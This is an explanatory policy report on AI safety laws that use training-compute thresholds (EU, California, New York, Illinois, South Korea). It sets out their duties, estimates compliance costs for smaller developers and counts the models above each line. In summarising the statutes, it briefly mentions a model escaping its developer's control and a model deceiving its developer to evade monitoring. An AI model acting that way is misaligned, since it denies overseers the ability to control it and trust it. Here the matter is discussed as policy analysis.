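# Who bears the costs of AI safety rules triggered by training compute: effects on smaller developers and poorer countries

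## How laws use training compute to decide who has duties

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to build an AI model. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have used it to decide which AI developers have safety duties to the public. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the law presumes that a model or its developer needs extra scrutiny. Developers above the threshold may have to assess whether their model could help somebody make a biological weapon, publish a plan for preventing that, and report serious accidents to a public authority. Developers below it have far fewer duties, and none under the American state laws.

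Five laws use training compute to help decide which developers have duties: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. The European, Californian and South Korean rules already apply, and the New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027. Some critics say the thresholds impose paperwork on firms that endanger nobody, while others say they miss dangerous models trained with little compute. Both criticisms depend on statutory details that public debate tends to skip, including which compute counts toward a threshold.

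### Counting operations

The models at issue consist of very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text or images, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. These calculations consist of additions and multiplications, each called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, after the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part.

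Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the speed each one sustains and by the length of the run. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips together, and each sustains 10^15 operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware. The cluster then performs 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^23 FLOP, the lowest threshold in any of the five laws, in under three hours. It reaches the European threshold for the riskiest models (10^25) in about twelve days and the American threshold (10^26), which is ten times higher, in nearly four months.

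The laws set their thresholds in FLOP, the total number of operations used to train a model. FLOPS measures speed, in operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly describes the legal thresholds as operations per second.

There is more room for dispute over which operations count toward the total. California's definition, reproduced in AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and adjusts it according to a score. A model can therefore finish its first run below the threshold and cross it months later. The New York State Senate's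 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same wording.

South Korea's science ministry has drafted a different rule. It would count all computation connected with training, including data preparation, but would let a developer leave out operations that did not materially improve the model's performance. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objects in its comment on the draft, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), that the ministry has not defined a material contribution. The objection is fair, because failed experiments and abandoned runs can use a large share of a laboratory's compute, and engineers could reasonably disagree about which of them helped. The missing definition makes no difference for a model far above the 10^26 threshold, but it decides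 whether the developer of a model close to the threshold has any duties at all.

### Why lawmakers chose it

A legislature worried about dangerous AI could regulate by capability, by use or by size of firm. Its real concern is capability, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and test results depend on who runs the tests and how hard they try. Regulating by use works well for a narrow product. The South Korean act also does this, in a separate part. Its opening articles list "high-impact" fields such as drinking water, medical devices and loan assessments (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, 2025). A general-purpose AI model, the EU's term for one that can do many kinds of task and go into many products, does not fit such a list because its maker cannot know where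 it will be used.

Developers can estimate their training compute in advance because they have to book the chips before they start. Afterwards, the amount they used can be checked against records such as chip counts, cloud contracts and run times. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, considering whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria do not mention compute, but it fits them fairly well, and few alternatives would meet all of them.

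In practice, the last of these is the weakest, because outsiders can check a model's training compute only if its developer discloses enough to work it out. To determine which models were above the thresholds in May 2026, CSIS had to rely on estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

Training compute also appeals to legislators because it rises with both capability and budget. Models trained with more compute have generally been better at a wide range of tasks, including dangerous ones, and have cost more to train. Legislators can therefore use one number to guess both how dangerous a model is and whether its developer can afford to comply. Using one number for both explains much of the appeal, but it also causes most of the problems, because either guess can be wrong on its own. A better training method can produce the same capability with less compute, and a young company can spend its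 investors' money on a very large training run while having almost no income.

Several regulators are reconsidering their compute thresholds. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says the 10^25 threshold is "currently under review". California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the state's threshold by 1 January 2027. South Korea's ministry set up a panel in March 2026 to study improvements to its act. BSA, a member of the panel, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right test.

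### From an executive order to state law

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained above that line. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the figure had influenced other lawmakers. CSIS finds it behind most of the state bills and describes it as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. California's legislature took it up in 2024 in SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener for models above 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million to train. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047 would have made developers build in a full shutdown, adopt safety protocols before training began and submit to yearly outside audits, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30% for later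 ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Although Newsom had objected to the scope of SB 1047, the new bill mostly changed the duties. It kept the 10^26 line, added a revenue test that further narrows who has the main duties, and dropped the requirements for a shutdown, protocols before training and outside audits.

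### The five laws side by side

In the table, a "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All three states use this threshold, so developers with less revenue avoid the heavier duties. The European fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act, and the Commission has been able to impose them since 2 August 2026. The South Korean entries come from *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary of the act and its final decree by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim.

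| Law and tier | Documents and safety work | Incident reports | Applies from | Maximum penalty | Text followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU**, general-purpose model: above 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language (indicative) | Technical documentation; copyright policy; public summary of training content | None | 2 August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
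| **EU**, systemic-risk model: presumed above 10^25 FLOP | All of the above; notice to the Commission; risk assessment and mitigation; cybersecurity | Serious incidents; the voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days by severity | 2 August 2025 | Same | European Commission, CSIS |
| **California**, frontier developer: above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report at each release; whistleblower protection | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 | No fine for this tier | AGORA |
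| **California**, large frontier developer | All of the above; published safety framework, reviewed yearly, covering security of weights; summaries of risk assessments; quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Same | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| **New York**, frontier developer: above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report, as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027 | No fine for this tier | New York State Senate |
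| **New York**, large frontier developer | Framework and summaries, as in California; disclosure statement every two years; share of the regulator's costs | Same | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | New York State Senate |
| **Illinois**, frontier developer: above 10^26 FLOP | Transparency report and whistleblower protection, as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027 | No fine for this tier | Illinois General Assembly |
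| **Illinois**, large frontier developer | Framework and summaries, as in California; yearly independent audit; yearly disclosure statement; share of the regulator's costs | Same | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in New York | Illinois General Assembly |
| **South Korea**: 10^26 FLOP or more, the most advanced technology, and a risk of wide and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights | Risk identification, assessment and mitigation over the model's life; risk-management system; results to the science minister | Draft rule: 24 hours, then follow-up reports 7 and 15 days later | 22 January 2026; grace period on fines of at least a year | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | Shin & Kim, BSA |

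Secondary accounts differ from the table on some points. CSIS says SB 53 takes effect in January 2027, but the law contains no start date, so California's default rule brought it into force at the start of 2026. CSIS also says Illinois allows 15 days to report ordinary incidents, but the act as signed allows 72 hours.

Of these schemes, the European one applies at the lowest level of training compute. The Commission's guidelines use a threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and the duties at that level are limited to documenting how the developer built the model and from what. Serious obligations begin at 10^25, where a model is presumed to belong in an upper tier. A provider may argue that its model does not belong there, and the Commission's AI Office may, as CSIS explains, add a smaller model. The Act describes the upper-tier duties broadly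 and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to demonstrate compliance. The code sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

European penalties can be much larger than the others. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. For a provider with €5 million in turnover, the maximum is three times its turnover, although regulators are unlikely to impose a fine close to that.

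The three American state statutes base their duties on "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model escaping the control of its developer or user, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This definition excludes discrimination, mass manipulation and ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot's help. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

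The main document is the frontier AI framework, which only large developers must publish. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that it uses internally. The company chooses the content but is liable if it doesn't follow the framework once it is published, so the state enforces promises that the company wrote for itself. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. That seems right but incomplete, because a careful company that commits itself to exact tests gives the attorney general more grounds to sue than one that promises little. New York's legislators may have had this in mind when they required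 developers to describe how they handle each subject "in detail", a phrase that California's statute lacks.

Developers below the revenue floor have light duties. Their transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Most of this would be on a product page anyway, and a developer may include it in the technical summary it already publishes with a model. The duty to report critical safety incidents is more serious, since these include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But the penalty clauses in all three states cover only large frontier developers. If a start-up below the revenue floor trains a model above 10^26 FLOP with borrowed money and conceals such an incident, it breaks the law but faces no fine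 under the statute.

New York adopted this scheme after first approving a harsher one. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute, barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, dates to 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the original text and adopted definitions that follow California's, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from before that spring cover a law that never took effect. The amended act is stricter than California's on deadlines and repeat violations, and it lets the state's financial regulator add reporting requirements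 by rule. It exempts accredited New York universities engaged in academic research.

Illinois went further with an act that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law with this requirement. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must see the unredacted documents, and must describe any material departure from the rules. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. From January 2027, a large developer's transparency reports must summarise assessments made under its framework, but Illinois does not require the framework itself until January 2028. Any company that is also subject to California's law will already have a framework, so the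 gap should do little harm.

South Korea's threshold matches the American number, but compute alone does not decide which models are covered, because a model must also meet two further conditions that call for judgment. The fine is negligible for anyone able to pay for 10^26 operations. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, a guide for Korean start-ups, explains that it applies once a business has disobeyed a corrective or suspension order from the ministry. The power to suspend looks like the more serious sanction. Regardless of training compute, a foreign company must also appoint a representative in the country if its total revenue reaches 1 trillion won, its revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won, or more than a million people in Korea use its AI each day.

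### Incidence and coverage

The incidence of a cost is economists' term for who ultimately bears it, which can differ from who the law requires to pay. New York, for example, charges the expense of running the RAISE Act to large frontier developers in proportionate shares. Suppose the bill is $6 million and three developers pay $2 million each. If each then raises the price of access to its models enough to recover half, the developers bear $3 million and their customers bear the other $3 million. Those customers may include a software firm in Lagos that has never trained a model.

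Coverage is the share of dangerous models, or of the developers who make them, that a rule reaches. If ten models can give expert help with a cyberattack and seven of them are above the threshold, coverage is 70%. When the South Korean ministry was drafting its decree in September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met the standard. The safety duty therefore covered none of the dangerous models that may have existed then, and it cost developers almost nothing.

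Lowering a compute threshold sometimes extends safety rules to more dangerous models while placing a heavier burden on small firms. But it can also cover harmless models and still miss a dangerous one that somebody trained efficiently, and a revenue floor can exempt a small firm whose model is as capable as its rivals'. In the findings of SB 53, the California legislature recognized both the burden on small firms and the risk from their models. It aimed to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the final act, the Department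 of Technology can recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

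## What compliance costs and how the cost varies with the size of the firm

California's legislators wanted SB 53 to spare smaller companies. Whether a safety duty burdens a small company more than a large one depends on how much of the compliance cost rises with company size. Some of that cost hardly rises, because a lawyer takes about as long to read the statute for a start-up as for Google.

### Fixed costs, costs per model and costs of use

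A developer's compliance cost for one year has three components:

C = F + m·n + v·q

A firm's total compliance cost for the year is C = F + mn + vq. F is the fixed cost, which the firm pays however many models it releases. Compliance work on each model costs m, and n is the number of models the firm releases that year. Each unit of use, say a million queries, adds a cost v, and q is the number of units. The burden on the firm is C/R, where R is its revenue for the year.

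The fixed cost F includes legal staff, the published safety framework, the procedure for reporting accidents, and the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires for employees who see a danger. A large developer must also update the whistleblower every month on its investigation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Evaluations, documentation and outside testing recur with each model, so they belong in m. California also requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified version of an old model, so the number of models n can be larger than the number of products a company sells if it keeps updating them.

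Monitoring costs rise with use, because more users mean more misuse to look for and more incidents to investigate. Security costs depend only partly on use. Defending the servers that answer queries gets more expensive with traffic, but guarding the weights against theft costs about the same for a thousand users as for a hundred million.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the research group LawAI, counts both paperwork and the expense of changing a product as compliance costs. C follows this definition, which leaves out opportunity cost, meaning what the firm would have earned by putting the same people to their best alternative use. At a small developer, where the engineers who build the model also test it, that loss may be larger than any cost recorded in the accounts.

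Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed cost F is $10 million and the other costs are zero. A firm earning $50 million a year pays 20% of its revenue, a share 1,000 times larger than the 0.02% paid by a firm earning $50 billion. Now suppose that each model release adds $1 million, that the small firm releases two models a year and the large one ten, and that costs tied to use add 0.1% of revenue at both. The small firm then pays $12.05 million, or 24% of revenue, and the large one pays $70 million, or 0.14%. The small firm's share is still about 170 times larger. These figures depend on the size of F, which nobody has measured.

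### What the published estimates cover

There is no audited figure for what any developer has spent to comply with the five laws. The New York and Illinois acts have not taken effect. For the other laws there are only projections, and most of these concern a superseded draft or duties unrelated to training compute.

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which The Future Society, a nonprofit, published while the Act was still being negotiated. The paper estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, which was stricter than the other texts under negotiation. The draft would have required the provider of any foundation model to involve independent experts in testing it, write extensive documentation and run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for keeping a product up to standard. The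 Future Society based its estimates on job advertisements, interviews with AI companies and evaluators, and the cost of product approval in other industries.

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, The Future Society assumed that five extra staff would work for three months on San Francisco salaries, with the best paid earning €424,906 a year. Outside experts would cost $3,000 a day for ten days a month, plus a flat €30,000 for support. The Future Society based the flat fee on industries where approval costs between €4,500 (low-voltage equipment) and €55,000 (construction products). It also assumed that more powerful models take longer to test and fail more often, so the chance of needing a second outside evaluation rises from 10% at 10^24 FLOP to 90% at 10^26.

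| Training compute | Internal evaluations | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality system | Total | Assumed investment in the model | Total as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1.99 billion | 0.07% |

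Compliance cost rises by about 70% from the first row to the last, while investment rises 33-fold. The Future Society called the cost negligible and recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were then discussing.

The cost of compliance looks negligible partly because The Future Society divided it by a high estimate of investment. It counted the full purchase price of the chips, arguing that a developer at this scale has to own them, and gave every model the same €41 million payroll, half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022. That payroll makes up two-thirds of the investment in the smallest model. A start-up with a quarter of the payroll would have invested about €30 million, and compliance would take 2.8% of it. At the top of the range, O'Keefe and Frazier put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at roughly $100 million in 2023, about a twentieth of The Future Society's figure, which would raise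 the share from 0.07% to about 1.5%. The European Commission also estimates that training at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, far less than The Future Society's €234 million. All these percentages are shares of investment, but revenue matters most to a young company. A firm with €5 million in revenue that trained a 10^25 FLOP model on its investors' money would spend about 20% of that revenue on compliance.

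The EU's cost figures concern another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats estimates from the 2021 impact assessment: €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers together, about €100 million for verification, and around €8,000 per system for documentation and information duties. It does not estimate the cost of the duties on providers of general-purpose models.

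The 2021 totals also cannot show whether the burden is heavier for small firms. Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act for SMEs* (2022) explains that the Commission assumed compliance costs were a constant share of the value of the AI market, which makes the burden the same for every firm. Intellera, a consultancy, modelled a typical small provider with €23.2 million in revenue and €3.4 million of spending on AI research and development. According to The Future Society, the impact assessment estimated that a quality management system would cost about €330,000. That would be 1.4% of this firm's revenue and nearly a tenth of its AI research and development budget.

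Officials and critics disagreed over whether to count that system. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation included it in his cost estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff called including it "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. Both may have been right about different firms. A maker of medical devices has had such a system for years, but a two-year-old software company probably has none. Leaving the item out hides the cost for the firms least able to pay it.

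The Commission's newer estimates are no more reliable. It surveyed companies that had signed its voluntary AI Pact and estimated that the high-risk rules would cost an average of 34% more if they applied before technical standards were ready. Two in five respondents gave no figure. Using the midpoint of each band of answers, the average is 34% only if those companies are counted as expecting no increase. Without them it is about 57%. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided", which seems fair.

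Official analyses of US bills often estimate the state's own spending. One, cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, estimated that a proposed California board on children's use of AI would cost $7.5 million to $15 million a year. California did estimate the private cost of initial compliance with its consumer privacy act, at about $55 billion. There seems to be no comparable figure for SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

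The available estimate for New York comes from AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, which used leading language models to read the bill as the legislature first passed it and estimate the hours needed to comply. The models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee, or $214,000 to $562,000 at an illustrative $200 an hour. The method is weak because a language model's guess is no substitute for a developer's accounts, and the legislature has since replaced the text. The estimate is still plausible for the paperwork, but it excludes the fees that will fund New York's new oversight office.

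These estimates put the cost of compliance between a few hundred thousand dollars and about $1.5 million per model, far below the $10 million in the worked example. With F at $1 million, the firm earning $50 million pays 2% of its revenue, which would be unlikely to close a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. But the estimates leave out some expensive items, including round-the-clock incident monitoring, the protection of weights against a capable thief, and the yearly independent audit that Illinois will require. California's legislators dropped a similar audit from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns.

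### Whether small firms carry the heaviest load

American data show that the smallest firms do not always carry the heaviest compliance burden, as they would if only fixed costs mattered. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to regulatory work. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely they relate to regulation and combined the scores with a federal wage survey of about 1.2 million establishments from 2002 to 2014. The average share was 1.34% on their strictest definition and 3.33% once they included tax compliance.

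The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees, then fell. Mid-sized firms' share was 47% higher than the smallest firms' and 18% higher than the largest firms'. Trebbi and Zhang reported the same figures in the version they published in the *Review of Financial Studies*. Large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. The smallest firms spend little because many rules exempt them, and Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that softer enforcement contributes. Mid-sized firms have the highest share because they have outgrown the exemptions but do not yet have enough compliance work to keep a specialist busy. Large firms still spend a lot in absolute terms. Jamie Dimon told J.P. Morgan Chase's shareholders in 2014 that the bank would have added 13,000 compliance and control staff in three years.

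This is the best evidence on the question, but it fits AI developers imperfectly. Trebbi and colleagues measured wages and, in an extension, equipment at existing firms. They did not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and building a compliance system, and they left out payments to outside lawyers and consultants. In surveys they cite, outside advice accounts for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but for a developer facing a new law for the first time, setup and outside advice could make up most of the cost. Headcount is also a poor measure of an AI developer's size, because a few hundred people can carry out an enormous training run.

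### Why firms stop just short of a line

Firms respond differently to an exemption that ends gradually than to one that ends all at once. Suppose a developer could train a model with either 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP or 1.2 × 10^26, and expects the larger model to earn $6 million more. If compliance costs $100,000 for each 10^25 FLOP above a threshold of 10^26, the larger model adds $200,000 in costs and the developer builds it. If $10 million of duties begin at the threshold, the larger model would leave the developer $4 million worse off than the smaller one, so it stays below. A rival that expects to earn $60 million more from the larger model would build it anyway. The sudden jump therefore leaves a cluster of developers just under the threshold and a gap just above it, where extra training brings in less than the duties cost.

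Most of the laws in force impose their requirements all at once when a developer crosses a threshold. A European provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP becomes subject to rules on risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and an American frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million must meet all the safety framework requirements the following year.

French labour rules show how a threshold can affect firm size. When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, report detailed information about its staff to the labour ministry, and meet several other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) examined French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees and sharply fewer at 50. The United States has no such pattern.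 In most economies the number of firms declines smoothly with size, so they compared the French data with that smooth curve and estimated how much the rules must cost firms to produce the difference.

In their model, a manager of ability α who employs n workers at wage w earns αf(n) − wn up to the threshold, where f(n) is output before adjusting for ability. Above the threshold the manager earns αf(n) − wτn − F, so the wage bill for all the firm's workers is multiplied by τ and the firm also pays a fixed cost F. The estimate of τ was 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, and the fixed cost mattered less. The loss to the French economy was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Much of the loss came from unemployment, and some from productive firms staying too small.

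Those percentages don't carry over to AI. They describe a whole national labour market, and a firm can control its headcount far more precisely than the compute used in a training run. Successive generations of models often differ several-fold in compute, so few developers at any one time will be choosing between 0.99 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

A developer may find it easier to reduce the compute it reports than to change its model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that loose counting rules would invite "creative compliance". A developer could leave out data preparation, abandoned versions of the model, or the training of a stronger model whose outputs were used to train the new one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs below $6 million for its V3 model, but Casper and colleagues point out that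 this figure omits the stronger model that helped to train it. A developer could also release a partly trained model openly, resume training from the public copy, and count only the second stage. To prevent this, the paper suggests counting anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so.

Strict rules for counting training compute can penalise safety work. California includes any later fine-tuning, so a developer moves closer to the threshold when it trains its model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude work that only reduces risks to society, provided they justify each exclusion in an itemised, auditable report. South Korea's draft rule, which leaves out operations that do not materially improve performance, might have a similar effect.

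### When the cost reaches customers

Whether a developer can recover a compliance cost from its customers depends on which part of C has risen. A fixed cost is the same whatever price the developer charges, so it does not change the most profitable price, and the developer's owners bear it at first. A cost per query does change that price. If many developers compete and all of them pay v, customers bear nearly all of it. If a covered developer competes with exempt ones, it loses business whenever it raises its price, so its owners absorb most of the cost. A monopolist whose demand falls linearly with price passes on half. A cost per model discourages developers from releasing the models with the smallest expected sales.

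The published estimates for AI rules consist almost entirely of F and m, so they imply little direct effect on the price of a query. A fixed cost can still raise prices for customers if it drives out the competitors that keep them low. Workers may bear some of the cost, as well as customers and owners. In the French case workers lost most, because firms wanted fewer of them and wages fell, while small exempt firms gained from the cheaper labour. AI researchers are unlikely to bear the cost through lower pay, because every laboratory is trying to hire them.

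The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which regulators began to enforce in May 2018, offers evidence on how regulation affects competition. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Small suppliers lost business because websites dropped them, regardless of what the suppliers spent on compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper with a larger effect, in which the law led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to exit.

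The concentration Johnson and colleagues found had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, whom regulators scrutinized most. This is a reason to expect lasting effects mainly where enforcement is serious. The comparison with AI is limited because the privacy law applied to suppliers of every size, while the compute thresholds exempt most small developers from the heavy duties. An exempt developer could still lose customers, since a hospital choosing a model, for example, might prefer a supplier that has published a safety framework.

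### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on how much to regulate AI, both argue that AI itself will cut these costs. Many of the tasks that safety laws require are done on a computer, such as running evaluations, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, drafting transparency reports, tracking changes in the law and writing to regulators. AI systems that can do this work alone should do it more cheaply than staff. But O'Keefe and Frazier say that AI will not provide physical security at data centres, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten waiting periods set by law. They consider the law professor Paul Ohm too optimistic in expecting the cost of compliance to fall close to zero.

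Technical progress can make regulation cost less than forecast. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, which cost much less than expected because renewable energy became cheaper. But Trebbi and colleagues found that American compliance costs rose by about 1% a year after inflation from 2002 to 2014, although office software improved a great deal over that period. When reports take less work to write, regulators may ask for more of them.

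Small firms would gain a lot from using AI for compliance work. If AI cut the illustrative $10 million fixed cost by 80%, the firm earning $50 million would pay 4% of its revenue instead of 20%, which might decide whether it survives. The firm earning $50 billion would pay 0.004% instead of 0.02% and would hardly notice. Relative to revenue, the small firm's burden would still be a thousand times heavier, as it would be after any equal percentage cut.

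The assumption that AI would cut compliance costs equally for all firms is probably too generous to small ones. Much of what AI cannot do is a fixed cost, including physical security and a person who checks the output and is accountable for it. Large developers can also use their strongest models before anyone else can buy them. O'Keefe and Frazier recognize part of this problem and suggest early access to restricted AI for firms that build compliance tools, possible subsidies for smaller laboratories, and enough competition among vendors to prevent overcharging.

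O'Keefe and Frazier's main proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. They sketch a law on exporting the weights of models that help untrained people engineer pathogens. It would start a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool existed to identify such models. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, be available to every covered firm on fair terms, and cost at most $10,000 per evaluation. These numbers are placeholders, but the price cap is about a tenth of The Future Society's lowest estimate for an outside evaluation, and a flat cap helps a small firm far more than a large one.

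The accuracy condition would be much harder to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, a tester would need about 300 models known to be dangerous, and the tool would have to catch every one. That many examples may not exist until long after the rule was needed. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger can bring a law into force too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools, and that it is hard to measure how much real firms would save. None of the five laws contains such a trigger, so developers that cross a threshold today must comply using whatever tools they can already build or buy.

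## Which developers are above the lines now and which will be

Few developers have crossed the upper thresholds, and most of them are well known. The main public record is the database kept by Epoch AI, the research group whose estimates CSIS used. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that in April 2025 the database held about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The first above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

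Secondary reports from spring 2026 disagree about the total. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* put the number of models above 10^25 at more than 30, up from 12 less than two weeks earlier. The 12 is probably a count of companies, because Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of just over 30 models came from about a dozen developers. It cannot be a full count of models, because Epoch AI had already found 24 by the end of 2024. The figure of more than 30 looks like the same mid-2025 total, repeated a year later.

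The total is probably now at least twice what the spring reports gave. Epoch AI's count rose by six between the end of 2024 and mid-April 2025, and all six models appeared in the last two months of that period. If developers have kept releasing 1.7 to 3 such models a month, there are now about 65 to 90. This is a crude extrapolation over twenty months, but it is a better guide to the current total than the spring reports.

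Tech Jacks Solutions named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral among the laboratories at this scale in April 2026. xAI is too, and the American start-up Inflection crossed 10^25 with its Inflection-2 model. All of these are American except Mistral, which is French. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated compute behind notable models.

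It is harder to tell which Chinese models are above the lines, because their developers often disclose little. Epoch AI searched two Chinese leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena, for models that scored above Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B, both known to be just under 10^25, and then estimated each one's training compute. The search could miss a large model that scores badly. It might also misclassify a model trained very efficiently if the developer published too little for a direct estimate. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that its online explorer leaves out models without an estimate of the quantity plotted, so charts made with it can show fewer models than the database holds.

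### What it costs to reach each line

The rental cost of a training run depends on the number of operations, the chip's speed, the share of that speed that training achieves (its utilisation) and the price of an hour on the chip:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second in the usual number format. At 35% utilisation, it does 1.26 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.9 million chip-hours and costs about $20 million at $2.50 per chip-hour.

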